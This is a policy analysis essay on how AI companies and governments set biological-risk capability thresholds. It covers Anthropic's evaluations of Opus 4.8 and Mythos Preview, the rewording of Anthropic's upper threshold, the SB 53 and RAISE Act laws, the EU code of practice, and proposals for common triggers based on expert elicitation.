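Anthropic has mostly judged models to be below the upper threshold by comparing them with other models. In April it judged that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, and it concluded that Opus 4.7 was too because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes the biology assessment as resting on this comparison.

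Anthropic used the same argument for Opus 4.8, and on that basis ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming and no trials with people. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. On nine general life-sciences tests, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. Anthropic also investigated two biological risk tests on which Opus 4.8, the newer model, had done better. It attributed one result to a grading script that had wrongly lowered Mythos Preview's score, and decided that the other did not indicate a material increase in risk.

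The comparison is reasonable, since a model that is weaker at nearly everything is unlikely to be more dangerous, and repeating a trial for every release would be slow and expensive. But it makes several judgements depend on one. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview, it was probably also wrong about Opus 4.7, and its reasons for clearing Opus 4.8 are no stronger. Three findings that a model is below the threshold are therefore much less reassuring than three independent assessments would be.

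### Doubt at the upper threshold

Anthropic has been more cautious at the lower threshold than at the upper one. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed the lower threshold, it classified the model as over. It classified Opus 4.8 as below the upper threshold while acknowledging uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise.

The news site gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring these capabilities biases verdicts towards "not crossed". If a company waits for positive evidence before it declares a threshold crossed, and that evidence is slow and difficult to collect, most models will be classified as below the threshold by default. The site favours intermediate warning levels.

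The consequences of crossing a threshold have also given Anthropic a reason to prefer the conclusion that its models haven't crossed it. Until February 2026, its policy implied that a model over the upper threshold would need protection against state-backed attackers, and that the company would pause if it couldn't provide that protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in the time available. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI describes the same incentive and notes that it could mislead the public about the risk.

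Attaching a harsh consequence to a threshold can make the threshold less protective. If crossing it means stopping work while competitors carry on, a company will want to be nearly certain before it acts, and its staff will find reasons to think that the evidence falls short. The company can act on a modest suspicion without losing much when the consequence is stronger filters.

Crossing OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, also has a harsh consequence, since development would have to halt. The GPT-5.5 system card nevertheless presents the biological tests as ruling out Critical capability, which at least puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI has not yet turned the threshold into something its published evaluations can measure, which makes the claim to have ruled it out less convincing.

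### What Anthropic conceded in version 3.0

Anthropic originally hoped that its thresholds would influence governments and competitors as well as control its own releases. In September 2023, it expected that when a model reached a threshold, such as being able to support biological weapons production from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and then use its evidence to persuade the others to act too.

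When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to them, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. It gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. Longer studies hadn't helped much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

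The precautionary approach worked inside Anthropic. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build much better filters, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would otherwise have made its models so hard to jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

But precaution did little to persuade anyone else. A company that says "we can't rule it out" has given a reason to accept the burden of protecting its own model, but has given a sceptical government little reason to impose that burden on everyone. Anthropic concedes that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

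Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would be early enough to protect the public but late enough for an alarm to convince people. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that risks are low before anyone can show convincingly that they are high. He thinks a company that paused during that period would mostly look as though it were raising a false alarm.

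He is probably right about how governments would have reacted in early 2026, but his argument leaves a serious problem unsolved. In biology, the evidence that would convince everyone might be an actual attack. If so, governments that act only on proof of danger will act too late, whatever the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the implied promise to pause. Since then, crossing the upper threshold has had a milder consequence: wider use of the existing protections, and advice to policymakers. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk assessment easier, because the company no longer imposes such a heavy penalty on itself for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

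### Rewording the upper threshold

Version 3.0 also placed a model over the upper threshold if the model could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and deploy weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. This wording caused trouble within two months.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, published in April, Anthropic acknowledged that if this sentence was read "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help. It called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks the policy was about, classified the model as below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anterola and colleagues, who quote these passages, conclude that Anthropic treated its own text as a poor proxy for the risk.

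The 26 May revision, version 3.3, changed nearly every part of the threshold's definition. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Significant help | Replacing one of a few world-leading specialists | Much harder to reach |
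| Team | For example, moderately resourced with expert backing | Well resourced, for example with recent PhDs | Slightly easier, because a stronger team needs less from the model |
| Work covered | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from designing the agent to spreading it | Harder |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Easier than a comparison with today's models |

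The new wording is weaker in some ways, but it also covers a case the old wording did not. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The difference in the first row matters most, though. By Anthropic's account, many models met the old wording, read literally, and Anthropic has not yet found that any model meets the new one.

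Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold. It says its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would work equally well for the new one.

Several facts support this. Anthropic disclosed the problem publicly in April, before it changed anything. It had also already applied something like the new standard when it cleared Mythos Preview because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, which are the abilities a team would hire a leading specialist for. The faulty sentence was only three months old, so it may just have been badly drafted.

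Anthropic also had less to gain from the new wording than it would have had a year earlier, because crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause. When it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold in June, it introduced protections for both thresholds anyway. Nor did it need the new wording to release Opus 4.8 two days after the change, because it could clear that model by comparing it with Mythos Preview.

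The other reading is that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models neared it. The order of events fits this reading, since models met the written threshold, the company then decided that the wording was wrong, and the new wording put them comfortably below the threshold.

The earlier texts also give this reading some support, because none of them mentions replacing specialists. Anthropic's first upper threshold for these weapons, added in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. The February 2026 version referred to significant help. Both describe making capable people more capable, which is different from replacing a specialist they lack.

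The rewording also excluded an important kind of help. If a team that already included a world-leading specialist used a model to finish five years of work in one, that would almost certainly have qualified as significant help under the old wording. It no longer qualifies, because the team didn't need to recruit anyone. This case is close to the uncertainty that Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card, so the new wording left out the danger that the company was least able to rule out.

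Anthropic has changed other requirements at convenient moments. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research so that a model would not cross it if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic gave a reason each time. For the change on insiders, it argued that the main danger was many users getting past the filters, which has little to do with employees stealing weights. The reasons are plausible, but each change made the requirement easier to meet.

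The dates support Anthropic's explanation better than the texts do. The company probably did narrow the threshold to the danger it had been worried about, and it did so openly. But "clarification" is too mild a word for a change that excludes most help to teams that already have the expertise. Anthropic's motives also matter less than its ability to revise the threshold after its models have met it. A threshold is written in advance to bind a company before it has a finished model to sell, and a company that can make such revisions is bound only by its own judgement.

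A written threshold should be changed if it is wrong. If many harmless models really did meet the old wording, keeping it would have made the upper threshold meaningless. Anthropic could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing the new text with a short list of cases, including the team with its own specialist, and explaining which cases met the old wording and which met the new.

### What result would be enough?

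The new wording describes the danger more precisely but is no easier to test. Nobody can run a trial in which a team designs and spreads a novel pathogen, so Anthropic has to infer from safer tasks whether a model could replace a specialist. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was below the upper threshold, but he objected that nobody had explained what higher number would have put it over. He says the usual procedure is to gather a lot of data and then decide by "vibes", though he concedes that this leads to good decisions most of the time.

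The difficulty, as with marginal risk, is that if each model is only modestly better than the last, no single step forces a decision. If the company set a number in advance, it would at least know when to stop and look again.

Fixed scores have problems too, because the result can depend on the rule for combining them. Before testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic defined a notable score for each of its automated tests related to the lower threshold. The model scored 77% on one long virology task, just under the notable score of 80%, and 89% on the other. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored more than twice the expert average. Opus 4.8 would have crossed the threshold if reaching one notable score were enough, but not if the rule required reaching all of them.

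An automatic rule can also act on a faulty test result. A rule based on the wrongly graded test would have restricted Opus 4.8 and cleared Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall. The grading script gave Opus 4.8 seven successes out of ten and Mythos Preview none. Anthropic's staff noticed the error because they were comparing the result with everything else they knew, and the company doesn't rely on that test for decisions about thresholds.

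Rigid procedures can make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, which the company found pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once missed the deadline by three days, and that the delay let its staff draw out the model's abilities better. Karnofsky worries that people who consider a requirement unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. A company with a fixed threshold would have an incentive to train its models to score just below it.

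These are good reasons to let people weigh all the evidence together, but weaker reasons to let a company do it alone, especially when one of its senior staff reports heavy pressure to reach a particular answer. GovAI notes that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, which helps, but the policy requires such a review only in narrow circumstances.

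Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz without giving up holistic judgement by naming in advance a result that would shift the burden of proof but not decide the classification. Doubt would then no longer count in the model's favour. In the latest exercise with expert teams, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company could announce, for example, that once several plans score 7, it will treat the next model as over the upper threshold unless it can show publicly why the model is still under. Its experts could still discount a flawed test, but they would have to explain why in public.

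## Why laws and technical standards need a common trigger

Anthropic could set a rule for itself and later drop it. A law or an industry standard would be harder to drop and would also bind competitors, but its drafters would have to decide when each company's duties begin.

### Does disagreement block standards?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A standard has to specify when a duty begins.
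2. Someone outside the company has to be able to check whether a model has reached that point.
3. Checking takes an agreed measure and an agreed level on that measure.
4. Biology has neither.

If all four are true, nobody can write a standard whose duties begin at a biological capability. Anterola and colleagues come closest to making this argument, since they want a common minimum threshold but found the biological evidence too limited to set one. They did derive a minimum for automated AI research, based on the rate of progress, that covers the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

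*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) illustrates why it helps to agree on a trigger in advance. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. The trigger guarded against both ignoring a real emergency and escalating a false one. When Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks this year, nothing followed. Panjabi thinks this was because nobody had decided in advance what should happen once it was crossed.

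Even if laws and technical standards need a common trigger, it doesn't follow that the trigger must be a capability. For example, a law can require companies to publish a safety plan once they reach a certain size.

Many laws require "reasonable care" and leave a court to decide what that meant after something has gone wrong. A legislature could impose the same duty on AI companies without setting a threshold. But this would be a weak protection against pandemics, because the court would rule after people had died, and no company could pay compensation for a million deaths.

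The third premise treats agreement on a measure and agreement on a level as the same thing. Drink-driving laws need an agreed measure, the amount of alcohol in the blood, but they don't need everyone to agree on the level. When Scotland cut its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres in 2014, England kept the higher one. Many drivers on both sides of the border presumably thought their own limit was wrong, but the police could still enforce it. A legislature can settle a disputed level by voting, but it can't create a way of measuring alcohol by voting.

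The argument depends mostly on whether biology has a usable measure. In one sense it does, because a law could require filters on any general-purpose model that outscores the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, and an outside tester could check the score. Every leading model would qualify. That would be acceptable if the law required only filters, which Anthropic already applies to its frontier models by default. It would be a serious problem if the law required developers to withhold those models, because a high score is weak evidence of how many more people could make a weapon.

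The fourth premise is therefore true only if the measure has to track harm rather than give a rough indication of it. How good the measure has to be depends on how burdensome the duty is.

### State laws that leave the threshold to the developer

No American state has tried even the rough version. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed the amendment that finalized the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

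The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes in detail how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists much the same disclosures for SB 53, and neither law sets the thresholds itself.

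One company's framework might require filters when a model makes novices five times as successful in a laboratory, while another's requires them when a model beats virologists on an exam. If either company built a model that beat the virologists but only doubled the novices' success, the first would release it without filters and the second would add them, and both would be obeying the law.

A prosecutor could act if a company broke its own framework or made a materially false statement about it, although New York exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures after a "holistic" assessment is much harder to break than a promise to apply filters above a stated score. The requirement for detail discourages vague wording, but the law doesn't specify how much detail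 is enough.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In New York, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If this rule had applied in May 2026, Anthropic could still have reworded its upper threshold as it did, because it published the new text and its reasons.

SB 53 provides few outside checks on developers. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a digest of the bill and its earlier versions, records that one draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The final law has no such requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, but the audit would have fixed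 only part of the problem, because the auditor would have checked each company against its own protocol, and a company with a lax threshold could have passed every year.

The legislators did settle one disputed question, though. Their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). So a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too. The law has in effect adopted a baseline close to Google DeepMind's, which is a world without generative AI, and that kind of baseline suits a rule for a whole industry.

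The choice covers information, but it is less clear how a court would treat an hour of troubleshooting that draws on a dozen public papers. The definition also relies on "expert-level assistance" and on whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and nobody has quantified either. Even so, the companies have argued about baselines for years, while two legislatures settled most of the matter in one sentence without waiting for them to agree. This suggests that a standard does not need consensus first.

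New York may go further, because its act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. No one has tested whether the office could use that power to set a common biological threshold, and it would face the same shortage of evidence as everyone else.

### The European code

The European Union regulates the form of a company's thresholds more closely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. The act binds these developers whether or not they sign the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

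The code requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

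This improves on the American laws. A company must set thresholds that can be measured, and it must think about the next tier before its model passes the previous one. It must also decide what risk it accepts, which the capability thresholds in most companies' frameworks don't state.

Each company still chooses its own tiers and decides for itself what risk is acceptable. The European code describes the biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and "significantly" is the same word that caused problems in the companies' frameworks. A tier based on an exam score, for example, would be easy to measure but might not be meaningful.

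The European Commission could resolve this through enforcement. If it rejected one company's tier as too lax and accepted another's, it would be setting a common level case by case, and the other signatories would notice. But it has had the power to fine companies under these provisions only since August 2026 (up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher), so it is too early to tell what it will accept. Its staff would also have to explain why a tier was too lax, which would require estimates of harm that scientists can't yet agree on.

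### Computing power decides who is covered

All three laws use the computing power spent on training to determine which companies they apply to. New York's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, and California's uses the same figure. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. The European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but a company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

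These numbers meet the first three premises well. Everyone can see where the duty begins, an auditor can check it from training records, and nobody had to agree about biology first. They work because they are used only to determine who must have a plan, not what it must contain, so a company that is wrongly included only has to write some documents.

The omissions are more worrying. The developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has duties under European law but none under American law, however good the model is at biology. The state laws cover only models built for general use, so they exclude specialised biological models. A genome model trained with ten times the limit would still be exempt, and so would the small viral-mutation predictor in the earlier example. The revoked US order had a separate, much lower limit for biological models, but no current American law seems to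 have replaced it.

### The White House accord

The US federal government prefers to leave the decision to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

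- Companies monitor their models during training and deployment for risks that include biosecurity.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer goes beyond what California requires, because the state legislature dropped outside audits from SB 53. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

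Panjabi identifies a bigger weakness for biology, which is that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An auditor can confirm that a company's system detects when its threshold is reached without assessing whether that threshold is set too late. Amazon and Microsoft have their own biological thresholds but are not among the six signatories.

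The accord could still lead to something firmer. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the meetings produced a shared biological test, the accord would have done more for standards than either state law, but nothing obliges the signatories to produce one.

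### What government testers can add

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test leading models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Their staff have also tried to break companies' biological filters and reported the weaknesses they found. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of this work in September 2025.

The institutes could supply much of the missing measure. Each company tests its own models with its own participants and scoring, so the same label can mean different things at different companies. A government institute can give several companies' models the same task and use classified knowledge about real threats to design it. Its results would be comparable even if nobody agreed on a passing score.

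Neither institute sets a threshold that companies must observe, and relying on voluntary access gives both a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A company that disliked an institute's findings could give it less access next time. The US government can act forcefully, as it did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5, but it acted suddenly and was not applying a published rule. Other companies therefore learned little about which capability would bring controls on their own models.

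### The cost of a stricter trigger

Even companies that wanted to be careful would have a financial reason not to act alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies with equally capable models are deciding whether to filter biology requests more strictly. If only one does, that company loses $100 million a year because frustrated customers take all their business to the other. If both do, customers can't avoid the stricter filters by switching, and each company loses only $30 million.

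| | Annual cost to each company that filters | Dangerous help still available |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filters | None | All of it |
| One filters | $100 million | Nearly all of it, from the other company |
| Both filter | $30 million | Little |

A responsible company might be willing to pay $30 million to remove most of the danger but refuse to pay $100 million to remove hardly any. Both companies could prefer the outcome in the last row to the one in the first and still end up in the first, because neither can reach the last row alone. A common trigger solves this by making them act together. Companies describe the problem similarly. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

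The example assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. In biology, companies often can't, as with Google DeepMind's classification of Gemini 3 Pro. Anterola and colleagues point out that when thresholds can't be compared, a company can justify a faster or wider release while claiming much the same commitments as everyone else. Customers who wanted to reward the most careful company wouldn't know which one it was.

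Some of the frameworks lack basic parts that others have. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, in which nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

Competition could plausibly push developers to weaken biological safeguards, but there is not much evidence so far that it has, at least among the leading developers. OpenAI could have undercut Anthropic's precautionary classification, but followed it within three months. Companies also fear being the one whose model helped cause an epidemic. Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's filters in August after complaints from users, some of whom could have switched to a competitor, but it had said from the start that the filters were stricter than it wanted. A smaller company with no reputation to protect might behave very differently.

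### What doesn't need a common trigger

One objection to requiring a common trigger is that governments can standardise a lot without agreeing on a level of concern. They could require every company to publish both groups' scores in an uplift trial, to test models with their filters removed, or to state the baseline. None of these requirements depends on how dangerous a model is. People who think the danger is trivial can report results in the same format as people who think it is enormous, which would make their disagreement easier to study.

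Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an even better example, because it happens at the point where a design becomes a physical thing. It works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a specialised model or a textbook. The US government wrote its first screening guidance in 2010, long before anyone had to interpret a language model's exam score. The drafters had to argue about which sequences were worrying, but they produced a working answer.

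The recent history of screening also suggests that disagreement about AI gets too much of the blame for missing standards. Panjabi wants screening expanded beyond DNA suppliers to cloud laboratories and benchtop machines, and reports that a bipartisan Senate bill has not moved since January. Disagreement over how much AI helps novices is not holding it up. Legislatures are often slow, and a standard can fail to appear for reasons unrelated to measuring AI capabilities.

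Incident reporting supports the objection less well, even though it also seems not to need a threshold. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For biological misuse, the relevant kind of incident is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. This let the drafters avoid saying how much dangerous help is too much, but it means the duty to report starts only after somebody has been harmed.

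Anthropic's five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying work would probably not count, because nobody has reported that any of them caused injuries. A regulator who wanted to hear about such cases would need a rule for which requests were serious enough to report, which again means deciding how much concern is enough. The threshold could be much lower than one for withholding a model, since a false alarm would only create some paperwork.

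Regulators in other fields do set limits despite similar disputes. The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills a thousand people differ by a factor of 100,000, and both countries enforce theirs. A company may even prefer a slightly wrong limit to an unpredictable one, because it can plan around a limit it knows in advance.

But those regulators usually find out whether they were wrong. If a country sets its drink-driving limit too high, the accident figures will show it within a few years. A biological limit could be far too lax or far too strict for decades without any visible sign of the error. A government can set a limit without agreement, but it will struggle to defend that limit against a company that calls it arbitrary, and to know when to change it.

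The word "blocks" therefore fits some standards much better than others.

| Standard | What its drafters must agree on or impose | Does the disagreement block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Which companies are covered | No, two states require it |
| Common methods for tests and reports | Method and format | No |
| Screening DNA orders | Which sequences and customers call for a check | No, although expansion has stalled |
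| Reporting misuse before harm occurs | A rough idea of what is serious | Partly |
| Filters and protected weights above a set capability | A rough measure, and a level that a government can impose | Not necessarily, but no US state or EU rule sets one |
| Withholding or halting a model above a set capability | A measure that tracks harm, and a tolerance that people will accept | Largely |

Accepting the argument too readily would do the most harm in the fifth row. Filters cost enough to matter to a company but much less than an epidemic, so a government could reasonably require them on weak evidence. It might choose a poor test and have to replace it a year later, but that would probably do less harm than letting the least careful developer decide that its model is below a threshold it designed itself.

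The argument is mostly right for the last row. A government that halted a model worth billions of dollars, and perhaps gave up some new medicines by doing so, would have to justify the decision with more than the model's high exam score. It could still use emergency powers, as the United States did in June, but companies could not plan for such decisions and other governments would have no particular reason to copy them.

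### Different governments want different things

Countries find it harder to agree on a common trigger because their governments are trying to protect different things. The European Union makes companies justify a risk before they go ahead. California and New York mostly want companies to be open about what they do. The Trump administration puts American leadership in AI first and sees most new rules as an obstacle to it.

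China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also lists the spread of knowledge about biological and other weapons among the risks of AI, but China and the United States have not agreed on shared rules. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such cooperation in the same week as the accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

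Rivalry between countries works like the rivalry between the two companies, but countries have fewer remedies. A country can't take its business elsewhere or sue, and it will be much less willing than a company to accept outside inspectors. Either government could suspect that a limit on biological capability was really an attempt to slow its laboratories. Because the models have so many uses, a limit on one dangerous ability might also hold back medicine, agriculture or military research, and each government would have to trust the other to accept the same loss.

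### Banning a use instead of limiting a capability

On 23 September 2026, six days before the accord, Amodei made an easier proposal to the UN Security Council by video, urging members to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He told them that AI was the top issue in global security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also called on governments to set global AI safety standards together, according to Sina's *Anthropic的CEO：由于安全的缘故，公司将放慢AI的研发进度* (2026).

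Of the two requests, only global standards would need a trigger, with all the difficulties above. A ban on a use depends on what a person is trying to do, not on how much a model helped, so a government can sign it without measuring uplift, choosing a baseline or deciding how many deaths are tolerable. The government doesn't have to give up any model, and vaccine researchers lose nothing.

Arden, Brell and Corvia, the three invented countries, could all sign. They have three separate rules because they disagree about how much risk to accept from a product that also does a lot of good. None of them sees any good in a biological weapon, so they all have zero tolerance for that use and the disagreement doesn't arise.

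Most governments have already agreed to ban biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing or producing biological agents without a peaceful justification. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required every state to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state groups. Both rules cover weapons made with AI.

The convention also shows how little a ban can achieve on its own. It has no inspectorate, and talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while Biopreparat employed thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. A ban on a use is easy to sign partly because violations are hard to detect, and another ban won't deter a terrorist who is willing to start an epidemic.

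A new ban could still be useful if it also gave companies and governments duties, such as sharing evidence of suspected misuse across borders. When Anthropic banned one operator's accounts, the operator returned within days. A warning might have allowed a competitor to refuse the same customer. It is harder to decide how much each company must do. If a treaty required developers to take "adequate" steps to prevent the forbidden use, someone would have to decide which models need strong filters. Arden would require them on fewer models than Corvia, and the negotiators would again have to argue about thresholds.

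## What evidence and judgements a common threshold would need

Negotiators trying to agree on a threshold could work from several proposals. The most ambitious is a minimum threshold for all companies, which Anterola and colleagues have outlined but do not think anyone can apply yet. Others require less agreement about biology and could start sooner.

### A minimum threshold for every company

The sketch uses the stage model, in which the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage. Experts would give a best guess and a range for how much an AI system improves each of those chances. A Monte Carlo simulation would then pick a random value from each range and multiply the values together, repeating this many times. The system would cross the threshold if its uplift at the 90th percentile of the simulations exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as a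 doubling of the chance of success.

Because a tenth of the simulations lie above the 90th percentile, a system would cross the threshold if the experts' estimates left even a 10% chance that it more than doubled attackers' success. Uncertainty therefore counts against the system. Suppose two panels assess the same model, and both think it probably helps attackers only a little, with a most likely uplift of about 1.3 times. The first panel is fairly confident, and its simulations reach 1.7 at the 90th percentile. The second is less confident, and its simulations reach 2.5, so the model crosses the threshold only under the second panel's estimates.

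A rule like this would settle how to classify a model when the evidence is unclear, which each company now decides for itself. It would also give a company a reason to prefer confident experts, so someone outside the company should choose the panel.

Anterola and colleagues add the condition that the uplift must be concentrated at the stages where the barriers are physical or depend on hands-on skill. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold by helping with planning, which models already do well, even if attackers still got stuck later. The sketch also requires expert-level scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, but the leading models already have them, so that requirement no longer distinguishes between them.

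Nobody can apply the threshold because nobody has estimated the uplift at those difficult stages, and there is no good test to base the estimates on. A suitable test would need to leave room for higher scores, be accepted beyond one company and cover the whole chain. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that met all three conditions.

| Measure | Room for higher scores | Accepted beyond one company | Covers the whole chain |
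|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No, one stage |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No, planning only |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not applicable | Partly | Nearly, but outsiders cannot repeat them |
| 32-step simulated cyberattack, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the candidate biological tests specifically measures delivery, the final stage, so a model could become more useful at that stage without any test score changing. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI is in charge of the consortium's risk modelling.

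Even with better data, someone would still have to choose the ratio. The suggested doubling comes from Anthropic's trials, where it referred to scores for a written protocol, and nobody derived it from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Righetti estimated about 2,000 expected deaths a year from very small groups without AI help. Doubling every attacker's chance of success would add another 2,000, so a regulator using this ratio would accept almost that many extra deaths a year before demanding anything. If the true starting figure were 200, the same ratio would allow only 200 more.

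The ratio also leaves out how many people try. A model that led twice as many people to try but did not change their chance of success would double the expected harm without moving the ratio any closer to the threshold.

### Asking experts in rounds

The missing estimates would have to come from structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for turning specialists' judgement into numbers. In the best-known version, the Delphi method, experts answer separately, learn what the others said and then answer again. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

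1. Each expert works alone and gives a best guess for every quantity, with the lowest and highest plausible values.
2. The experts discuss their first estimates together.
3. Each expert can then revise those estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second set of estimates.

The experts answer for several levels of capability, such as completing an easy test task or a much harder one. The organisers can therefore write down what a result would mean before anyone tests the model.

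This method could help considerably with a dispute like the one between Arden and Brell, the invented countries whose scientists disagreed about how much a model helped attackers. The scientists would have to give numbers, with reasons, for the same attacker, stage and period. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear once they noticed that they had been picturing different attackers. The rest would be a disagreement about facts, and everyone could see which stage it concerned.

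Brell and Corvia would gain nothing from such a panel, because they already agree on the facts and the panel does not decide how much risk is acceptable. An expert who dreads an epidemic may still raise their estimates slightly, but written reasons make this easier to spot.

Discussion may do more than careful questionnaires to bring risk judgements closer together. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, students rated the risk of several projects, worked through questions based on official US guidance, and then rated the projects again. Their ratings hardly changed. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters moved closer to agreement after seeing both one another's predictions and new data.

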